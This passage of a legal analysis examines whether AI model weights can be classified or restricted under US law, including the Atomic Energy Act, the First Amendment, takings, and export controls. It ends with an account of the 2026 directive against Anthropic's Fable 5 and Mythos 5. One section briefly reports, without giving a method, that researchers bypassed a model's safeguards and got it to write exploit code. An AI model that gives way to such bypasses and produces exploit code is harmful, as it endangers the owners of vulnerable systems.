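*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) makes the strongest case on the other side. Paradis, a practising lawyer who also teaches at Columbia Law School, argues that weights are data representing a huge collection of human speech, and that only the algorithms are instructions. On his account, the developer decides what goes into the collection and how much each part counts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive, even if software does much of the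 curating.

Paradis also argues that numbers can be speech even if people can't read them. The pits in a compact disc mean nothing until a machine decodes them, yet the government cannot freely ban recordings. He adds that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would express a different view of the world from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. The comparison with a disc is weaker than he suggests, because a disc plays back what a person chose to record, whereas a model mostly produces sentences nobody wrote or approved in advance.

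Each side in a nuclear case would have trouble keeping its arguments consistent. To show that the Act covers the weights, the government would argue that they contain a weapon fact and that publishing them communicates it. It would then have to persuade the same judge that weights are merely machine instructions and communicate nothing. The company would deny that the weights contain the fact while claiming that they express ideas. Lawyers may argue inconsistent positions in the alternative, but the conflict probably hurts the government more, because Restricted Data law is about what people learn. A ban on weights that help people break into computers could instead be about what the software does.

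Users may have rights of their own. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment could limit a ban on using a model, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because its object code is not speech. He thinks this rarely matters for weights, because most people use models over the internet. But classification would also end the company's public service, so those users would lose access too. They would still have to show standing to sue. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, considers it an open question who besides the developers could bring such a case.

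Existing law seems to favor the government's position that weights in general are not speech. That advantage would shrink if the company could prove that researchers study the file, or if the Supreme Court took the gun case and ruled that code counts as speech without further evidence that it is expressive.

### What the government would have to prove

If releasing the weights is speech, an order forbidding it in advance is a prior restraint, the kind of censorship American courts are least willing to allow. In the leading case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused 6–3 to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War.

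The Court's short unsigned opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden. Lawyers usually quote the test from a concurring opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, who could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Mark and Scher attribute this test to the whole Court, but only one other justice joined Stewart's opinion. Judge Warren used the test in the Progressive case, and another judge would probably start from it too.

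Irreparable damage would be the easiest part to prove, because nobody can recall weights after people have downloaded them. Proving that the damage is direct and nearly certain would be much harder. Suppose that, for harm to follow, a hostile government must get the fact out of the model, recognise that it is right, already have the nuclear material, and have been held up by not knowing this fact. If each of these has an 80% chance, independently of the others, the chance of all four is

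0.8⁴ ≈ 41%.

At 50% each, the combined probability falls to about 6%. These numbers are hypothetical, but they illustrate how hard it would be to prove that harm would "surely" result. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for restraining publication on the basis of a speculative risk, even the risk of human extinction. The government would have better evidence for the danger of nuclear weapons than for most dangers from AI, because the effects of a bomb are well known, but it would still have to show that releasing these weights would lead to that harm.

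The Atomic Energy Act gives the government some help because section 232 authorises injunctions. In the Pentagon Papers case in 1971, several justices stressed that Congress had not authorised the courts to stop the newspapers from publishing. Judge Warren considered the existence of a specific statute a vital difference between that case and United States v. Progressive, which he heard in 1979.

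The government would prefer a lower standard, intermediate scrutiny, which courts apply when a law is aimed at what something does and restricts expression only incidentally. The law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. The order in *Corley* survived under essentially this standard. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that a law forcing the sale of the video app affected speech, but upheld it under this standard and largely accepted the government's predictions about national security. The standard fits a secrecy law badly, because the purpose of such a law is to stop people from learning certain facts. It would fit better if the government were worried about the model running simulations or operating laboratory equipment.

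A judge might also apply strict scrutiny, which normally applies when a law singles out speech for its subject matter. The government must then show that it has a compelling interest and has restricted no more speech than necessary. Paradis favours this standard and notes that national security laws have sometimes met it. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), for instance, the Supreme Court allowed the government to bar a group from giving legal training to designated terrorist organisations.

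The government's interest in keeping nuclear secrets is clearly compelling, so the parties would dispute how much it restricted. Classifying all the weights would suppress millions of harmless answers and bar most of the company's own engineers from their work. The company could propose keeping the weights private and filtering out nuclear answers. If the filter worked, this would protect the secret and restrict less speech. The company could also point to any website or rival model that already gives the same fact. The government would reply that nobody can separate the secret from the rest of the weights in an open-weight model.

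Judges usually defer to officials on national security, but not always. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had called Anthropic a supply chain risk in retaliation for public criticism, not because of a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. A developer with similar evidence about the department's motives would have a much better chance in court, even if its model contained secret information.

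The department's rule requiring review before publication is more vulnerable than a court order. Mark and Scher explain that a licensing scheme for speech must have clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and that the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. The department's rules set no deadline for the Secretary's decision on private work and do not require the department to explain it. If weights are speech, the review requirement probably could not survive in its present form. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building such protections into any licensing scheme for weights, whether or not weights are speech.

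If the judge treats release as speech, the company would probably defeat a ban based only on general fears of proliferation. Specific intelligence would change that, such as evidence that a hostile government had the material for a weapon but lacked the fact the model gives. The company would also have a much weaker case if it had received classified information under a secrecy agreement, because courts enforce such agreements.

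### How much weight the Progressive ruling carries

The government's best precedent on nuclear secrets is the 1979 order against The Progressive. Because it is one federal trial judge's ruling, it does not bind the other judges of the same court, or even the same judge in a later case. It therefore has even less force than Mark and Scher suggest when they write that it does not bind courts outside its own jurisdiction. The order was also only a preliminary injunction, based on Judge Warren's prediction of who would win at trial. The government dropped the case before a trial was held, and the appeal ended without a ruling.

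A judge in a new case would still read the decision closely because there is almost nothing else on the subject. Its most persuasive part is probably Warren's finding that the Act can apply to a private author who never saw a classified document. His estimate of the danger is less persuasive, because the article was published later that year and no country is publicly known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of it. The government could answer that a foreign weapons programme would not disclose that it had used the article.

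Zhang and Henderson see the case as a guide to how courts would treat AI models. They focus on the government's claim that Morland had combined concepts that nobody had disclosed "in conjunction with one another". The analogy works fairly well for a model's answer. It is weaker for the weights, because Warren could compare each passage of a finished article with the experts' affidavits. A judge in the company's case would have a file that produces different answers to different questions, and would depend on the testers to explain what it contains.

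The ruling would matter more if the government could show that the facts closely match because the model reliably explains a central feature of weapon design that no public source describes correctly. If the model supplied only one minor number, the judge could easily distinguish the case.

### Whether a developer can know what is secret

The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. The company would argue, as The Progressive did, that the Act gives no such notice because the classification guides are secret and officials follow the "no comment" policy.

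Courts have rejected similar complaints. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld the Espionage Act's broad phrase "relating to the national defense", partly because prosecutors had to prove that the defendant intended to harm the United States or had reason to believe harm would follow. Section 224 of the Atomic Energy Act has similar requirements. Warren also found the Act clear enough as it applied to an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. People whose conduct clearly falls within a law usually cannot challenge the law on the grounds that it is unclear for others.

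The gun cases show that whether a law is too vague depends heavily on what it describes. The trial judge in New Jersey thought an ordinary person could tell which files the state had banned, because the law specified both the type of file and what a printer could make with it. But Tom's Hardware reports that in 2026 a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule on gun kits, partly because he found it too vague. Classified weights would be harder for a company to recognize than printer files for guns, because it cannot tell by looking at weights that they hold a secret.

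The timing of the government's warning would probably decide whether the company had fair notice. If prosecutors charged the company over weights it had released before any warning, it would have a strong argument that it lacked notice. In this lawsuit, however, the department has already told the company that the file is secret, so the company has fair notice about that file. It still lacks notice about its next model unless officials tell a cleared employee which fact caused the problem.

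### Compensation for weights nobody may sell

If the company loses on these points, it could still sue for money under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The company would normally bring this claim in the Court of Federal Claims in Washington, and the weights would stay classified even if it won.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property protected by the Takings Clause, which should cover weights that a developer keeps secret. But a regulation that only lowers the value of property is often not a taking. Courts consider how much value the owner lost, whether the owner reasonably expected to be free of the restriction, and what kind of action the government took. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court refused compensation to traders whom Congress had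 forbidden to sell objects made with eagle feathers. The traders could no longer make their usual profit, but they could still keep, display or give away the objects.

Classification is harsher because the company could not give its weights away, and could not keep them without clearances and approved computers. The company would argue that it had no reason to expect this, since the government had never applied the Atomic Energy Act to a commercial language model. The government would answer that the Act is older than the company, and that nobody has a right to payment for giving up something that endangers the public.

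In the Atomic Energy Act, Congress revoked existing patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons and promised the owners just compensation, but it made no such promise to people whose private information turns out to be Restricted Data. The company could argue from the patent provision that Congress thought it fair to pay, while the government could argue that Congress knew how to promise payment and chose not to for private information.

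The government's defense against a takings claim seems stronger if it only restricts what the company does with the weights. Its defense would be weaker if officials took the only copies or a weapons laboratory started using the model, because courts are much more willing to find a taking when the government itself seizes or uses property. An open-weight developer might win less money than a closed one because it had planned to give the weights away, so it would have to prove how much it expected to earn indirectly from them.

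### Trying a case on secret evidence

The most important evidence in the lawsuit would be the testers' questions, the model's answers and an expert's explanation of why they matter. All of it could be Restricted Data. Section 181 of the Act requires special procedures for such data, with "minimum impairment" of the parties' usual rights, but only in the department's own proceedings, so in a lawsuit the judge would have to decide how to protect the evidence. The judge could read the secret record privately and let company lawyers with clearances read some or all of it. The lawyers could not discuss the details with the company's engineers, who would be most likely to notice that a tester had asked leading questions or mistaken the model's lucky guess for knowledge.

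The AI company would have a right to some of the evidence. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the government should have shown a Chinese-owned company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before the president ordered it to give up its American wind farm projects on security grounds. For the AI company, such evidence might include how many times the testers asked each question and how consistent the answers were, if those figures revealed nothing about weapon design. An independent expert with a clearance could check the classified evidence.

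Who sues first may matter a great deal. The government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a civil case. If the developer is suing and cannot prove its claim without that evidence, the judge may have to dismiss the case. If the government is seeking an injunction, it needs the evidence to win, so withholding it would weaken its own case. A developer that sues early to clarify its legal position therefore gives up an advantage that The Progressive had as a defendant.

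The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, which expressly covers Restricted Data, lets a judge in a criminal trial replace secret documents with summaries if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence. But prosecutors often avoid such trials because a trial might confirm or reveal secrets. Mark and Scher mention Ben-Ami Kadish, an American arrested in 2008 for passing documents to an Israeli agent. Some contained Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, yet prosecutors charged him under espionage law rather than the Atomic Energy Act. The government would have the same worry about a trial over a model that anyone could run and query at home.

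Secrecy rules give the government an advantage in a civil case, particularly if the company is suing. A judge who insisted on an independent expert with a security clearance would remove much of that advantage. The case might also end before anyone tested the evidence. In June 2026 Legion, a company that makes software for lawyers, sued over an export order that had cost it access to one of Anthropic's models, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. The government lifted the order after only a few weeks, as Mint reported in *The Anthropic Fable ban is over*. A developer would get a final ruling on its weights only if the government kept defending the classification for years, long after newer models had replaced the one in the case.

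## Other legal powers over weights and those used in 2026

A lawsuit over Restricted Data could easily outlast the model at issue, so an official who wanted to stop a release might prefer a different legal power. In 2026 officials limited access to several frontier models without using the Atomic Energy Act. They were worried about cyber attacks, not nuclear secrets, but officials could use most of the same methods in a nuclear case.

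### What an official could use instead

Some of these powers can stop a release to anyone. Others stop only transfers to foreigners, who may include a company's own employees in the United States.

| Instrument | Trigger | Reaches privately made weights? | What it stops | Speed | Known use on a commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | The weights contain or reveal protected nuclear data | Possibly, but no court has decided | Release to anyone without clearance | Immediate in theory, but a signed decision could take months | None |
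| National security information | An official finds that disclosure would damage national security | Only if the government owns, produces or controls them | Release to anyone without clearance | Fast once an authorised official decides | None |
| Invention Secrecy Act | A patent application that a defence agency thinks harmful to publish | Only what the application describes | Disclosure to anyone without permission | Weeks or months after filing | None |
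| Commerce Department export controls | An entry on the control list, or a letter to one company | Yes, though open publication may be exempt | Transfer abroad or to foreign nationals | Hours, by letter | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| Part 810 | Sharing nuclear technology with foreigners | Possibly, if they hold reactor or enrichment know-how | Transfer abroad or to foreign nationals | The duty always applies, but permission can take many months | None |
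| Contract or persuasion | A signed term, or an official's request | Yes, if the company agrees | Whatever the company accepts | Days or less | Mythos and GPT-5.6, 2026 |

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private work only if somebody tries to patent it. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office orders the applicant to keep the invention secret for up to a year, and can renew the order. An applicant who disobeys can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. A developer has no reason to put a trillion weights in a patent application, so the Act would matter only if the company tried to patent a training method or an enrichment process its model had devised.

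The Department of Energy's Part 810 rules restrict the help Americans may give to foreign nuclear programmes. They cover technology for reactors, uranium enrichment and reprocessing, so they are a better fit for a model that has generated a new enrichment method than for one that has output a fact about a bomb. They exempt information that is already public.

Export controls are more flexible. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists goods, software and technology that need a licence for export to some destinations. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company immediately and without public notice. Just Security notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United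 States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

The export regulations do not apply to published technology or software. A developer that planned to publish its weights would argue that this exemption covers the release itself. The government could answer that the weights are unpublished, and so need a licence, until they are released. If the developer is right, export controls are weakest against open-weight models, whose release nobody can undo.

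A contract binds only a company that signs it, and a request has no legal force. But a request can still work well on a company that depends on officials' goodwill, as the Department of Energy's lawyers partly admitted to Congress in 1980.

### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The Commerce Department first put weights on its control list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule mostly concerned chips, but it also required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many destinations. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second would need

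10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹¹ seconds,

or about 3,200 years, so only companies that could run many thousands of chips together would reach the threshold. The rule exempted weights that anyone could download. It therefore would have made it harder for a company to send its private weights to a foreign data centre, but would not have stopped the same company from posting them on the internet.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the rule as rescinded, while the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. This difference matters somewhat in practice, because officials could revive an unenforced rule faster than they could write a new one.

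### Requests and the June executive order

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was offering a small group of users an early version of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. According to HSF Kramer (2026), another law firm, the users were a few dozen security vendors, large technology companies and the US government. The White House then asked Anthropic not to widen access. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, gives two apparent reasons. Officials feared that the model's cyber capabilities would reach the wrong people, and they doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. The second reason concerns the government's own supply and has little to do with danger.

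No law gave the White House power to compel Anthropic. The company could have refused, but it was already in a serious dispute with the Pentagon. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which created a procedure for this sort of arrangement. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks, or standard tests, of what AI models can do in cyber attacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

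All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or publishing a model. The order also does not mention nuclear weapons. A model with modest cyber skills could fall below the NSA's threshold and still output a protected fact about nuclear weapons, and only separate tests such as NNSA's would detect this.

In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposed that the tests be assessed by federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. It also proposed that the government publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The same objection applies to Restricted Data, because the Department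 of Energy both writes the secret guides and judges who has produced something listed in them. Adding an assessor would take time, but cleared outsiders could check the tests without making them public.

In an early example of the voluntary approach, OpenAI agreed to a government request to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this release, on 26 June, a short-term step towards wider release. Executive Order 14409 was then less than a month old, and the agencies had not yet published the procedures for it.

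### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

By then the government had already used compulsion against Anthropic. The company had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, at 5:21 p.m. that Friday. HSF Kramer reports that the government gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

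Bloomberg published the letter four days later. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to send either model out of the United States "in any manner", to move it between foreign countries or within one, or to release it to a foreign person in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter.

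Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The letter did not bar American citizens from using Fable 5, but they lost access too, so a power over foreign transfers had the effect of a domestic ban for 18 days. Any developer that lets people sign up without proof of citizenship would have the same problem. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect nationality data, so a future order might disrupt fewer people.

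The letter gave two legal grounds. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to foreign military intelligence.

Both grounds have weaknesses. The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown found no precedent for that, although it thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, questioned the interim controls, asking Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires for emerging technology.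 They also asked what evidence showed a military intelligence risk and whether other models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

### Whether using a model is an export

The directive's most doubtful step was to treat a foreigner's access to a running model as an export. A user of a closed model receives its answers, not its weights. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown points out that those opinions were still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

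The government could argue that access to a model may amount to a slow transfer of its technology, because a foreign laboratory could copy the model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this. Harvard Law Review finds the argument weak, because BIS has said that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The regulations also exclude object code from the deemed export rule, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

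*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers two other targets, a model's weights and its answers. The weights are the easiest to fit within the regulations because they are the technology itself, but controlling them would mainly affect foreign engineers at the company, including some who might be needed to fix the problem, and would not affect ordinary users. A model's answers might also be controlled technology, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

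That theory did not help the government much in June, because the letter named the models but no controlled item that their answers would help someone make. The theory would be stronger in a nuclear case. BIS already controls certain machine tools and other equipment that a country could use to make nuclear material or weapon parts. If a model explained how to build such a machine, officials could name the item and the answer needed to produce it.

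A company that planned to publish its weights could not use the remote-access argument, because a foreigner who downloaded the file would have the whole model. It would have to rely on the exemption for published software or on the First Amendment. The deemed export rule might apply less widely than Rozenshtein assumes. If a judge treated weights as object code, showing them to a foreign employee in California would not be an export, though sending them to an office in London still would be.

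The Treasury might also be able to restrict weights through sanctions, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Congress barred the President from using the underlying law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. A developer could argue that weights or a model's answers are informational materials.

### The evidence, and why the controls were lifted

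The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside experts agreed with it. More than 80 security specialists signed an open letter against the controls. Its organiser, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that Amazon had only got past a protection that competing models lacked. He contrasted the case with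 an aviation regulator grounding an aircraft, where the manufacturer knows which rule it has broken and what it must do to fly again, whereas Anthropic had no written standard to meet.

David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein, he called the source of the report highly credible and said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. He also said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5, and the company had refused. An unnamed senior official told FOX Business that Anthropic's handling of the problem had created a lack of trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If Sacks's account is right, the directive was less sudden than it looked. But a company's attitude is a poor reason for a control that is supposed to depend on the risk of diversion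 to foreign military intelligence.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which he attributed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true if officials thought even strong safeguards were not enough for this model, but neither CAISI's assessment nor the Amazon report has publicly settled the matter.

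S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler also said his bureau did not need the interagency review it uses for licence applications. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy normally take part in that review. In a nuclear case, the Commerce Department could therefore send a letter without formal agreement from the Energy Department, which knows whether the model's answer is secret.

Commerce relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June, after daily talks, Lutnick allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 and extended access to their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes him as finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

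Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own count, blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. The government had therefore used compulsion to get several things that Executive Order 14409 had presented as voluntary. Kessler told the committee that other developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's procedure.

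No court has ruled on any of this. Anthropic chose to negotiate, and Legion, a legal software company that had sued because its Canadian staff lost access, dropped its case after the models returned, according to its law firm Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). An official who found a nuclear secret in a closed model could therefore still send a similar letter, and would probably get the model withdrawn long before a judge decided whether the letter was lawful.

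### Proposals for a born-classified category for AI

None of these alternatives gives the government the kind of control that the Atomic Energy Act gives it over nuclear data. Congress could copy the Act and make certain information about AI secret from the moment anyone produced it. Such a law might cover the weights of the most capable models, the methods for training them, or both.

Mark and Scher, discussed in the previous section, concluded that the government would need a new act of Congress to classify AI research. This seems right because the Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear subjects, and the executive order on classification excludes private work that the government does not control. The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research not clearly related to national security.

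Some people in the technology industry believe officials have considered it anyway. In December 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said on a podcast that he had met Biden administration officials that spring and objected that nobody could restrict the mathematics behind AI. By his account, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to this mathematics if it had to.

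Andreessen's conversation with the officials may well have taken place, but it is weak evidence of a plan. He did not name them, so it is hard to check what they said or how seriously they meant it. Published policy was also less restrictive than the plan he described. In July 2024 the Commerce Department advised against restricting open weights for the time being, and the administration's memorandum that October relied on voluntary tests. The historical claim is exaggerated too. The government did keep parts of weapon physics and fusion research secret, but Department of Energy rules presume that mathematics and theoretical physics are unclassified.

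The best argument for a new category is that stolen weights are more useful than most stolen nuclear secrets. A country that steals a bomb design still has to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium, which is harder than getting the design, whereas someone who steals a dangerous model's weights needs only computers, which are sold commercially. A rule that applied as soon as weights were created would also protect a model during the weeks before anyone had tested it, when it might already be valuable to a foreign government.

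This argument supports control of finished weights much better than control of research. Nuclear secrecy began when the government employed nearly everyone who understood the subject and owned nearly all the material. But private companies and universities in many countries developed modern AI and published most of the basic methods. An American secrecy law also could not have stopped the release of GLM 5.2, a new Chinese open-weight model. Stamos pointed to it on the day of his interview and said it was only slightly behind one of Anthropic's best public models on many programming tasks.

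Secrecy would also hinder AI research. Rozenshtein warns that even an export control on weights would make it very difficult for American companies to hire the foreign researchers they depend on. Classification would exclude those researchers completely, along with most of the Americans who study whether models are safe. A scientist with a new idea for training models would also have to guess whether discussing it was already illegal, as Morland's editors had to with his hydrogen bomb article.

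The government had a similar dispute over encryption research. In 1978 the NSA had secrecy orders placed on two private encryption inventions, then backed down after the inventors complained publicly. That year its director, Bobby Inman, said he would like the same authority over encryption research that the Department of Energy had over atomic energy research. Congress did not grant it. In 1981 a panel of academics and NSA staff instead recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. George Davida, one of the inventors from 1978, sat on the panel and dissented. Encryption research continued in the open and produced the encryption that protects online banking. The NSA's fears were reasonable, since foreign governments could use the same research to hide their messages, but the country benefited greatly from the research staying open.

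More recent proposals are narrower. Rozenshtein wants Congress to decide when officials may switch off a frontier model, by what standards and through what process. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued a few days before the directive that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors find its risks unacceptable, with safeguards against political favouritism. Under either proposal, officials would act on a particular model after somebody had tested it, and researchers could keep discussing their ideas. Such a law would give developers much clearer notice than the Atomic Energy Act does, but assessors testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons would still need security clearances to know which answers were secret.
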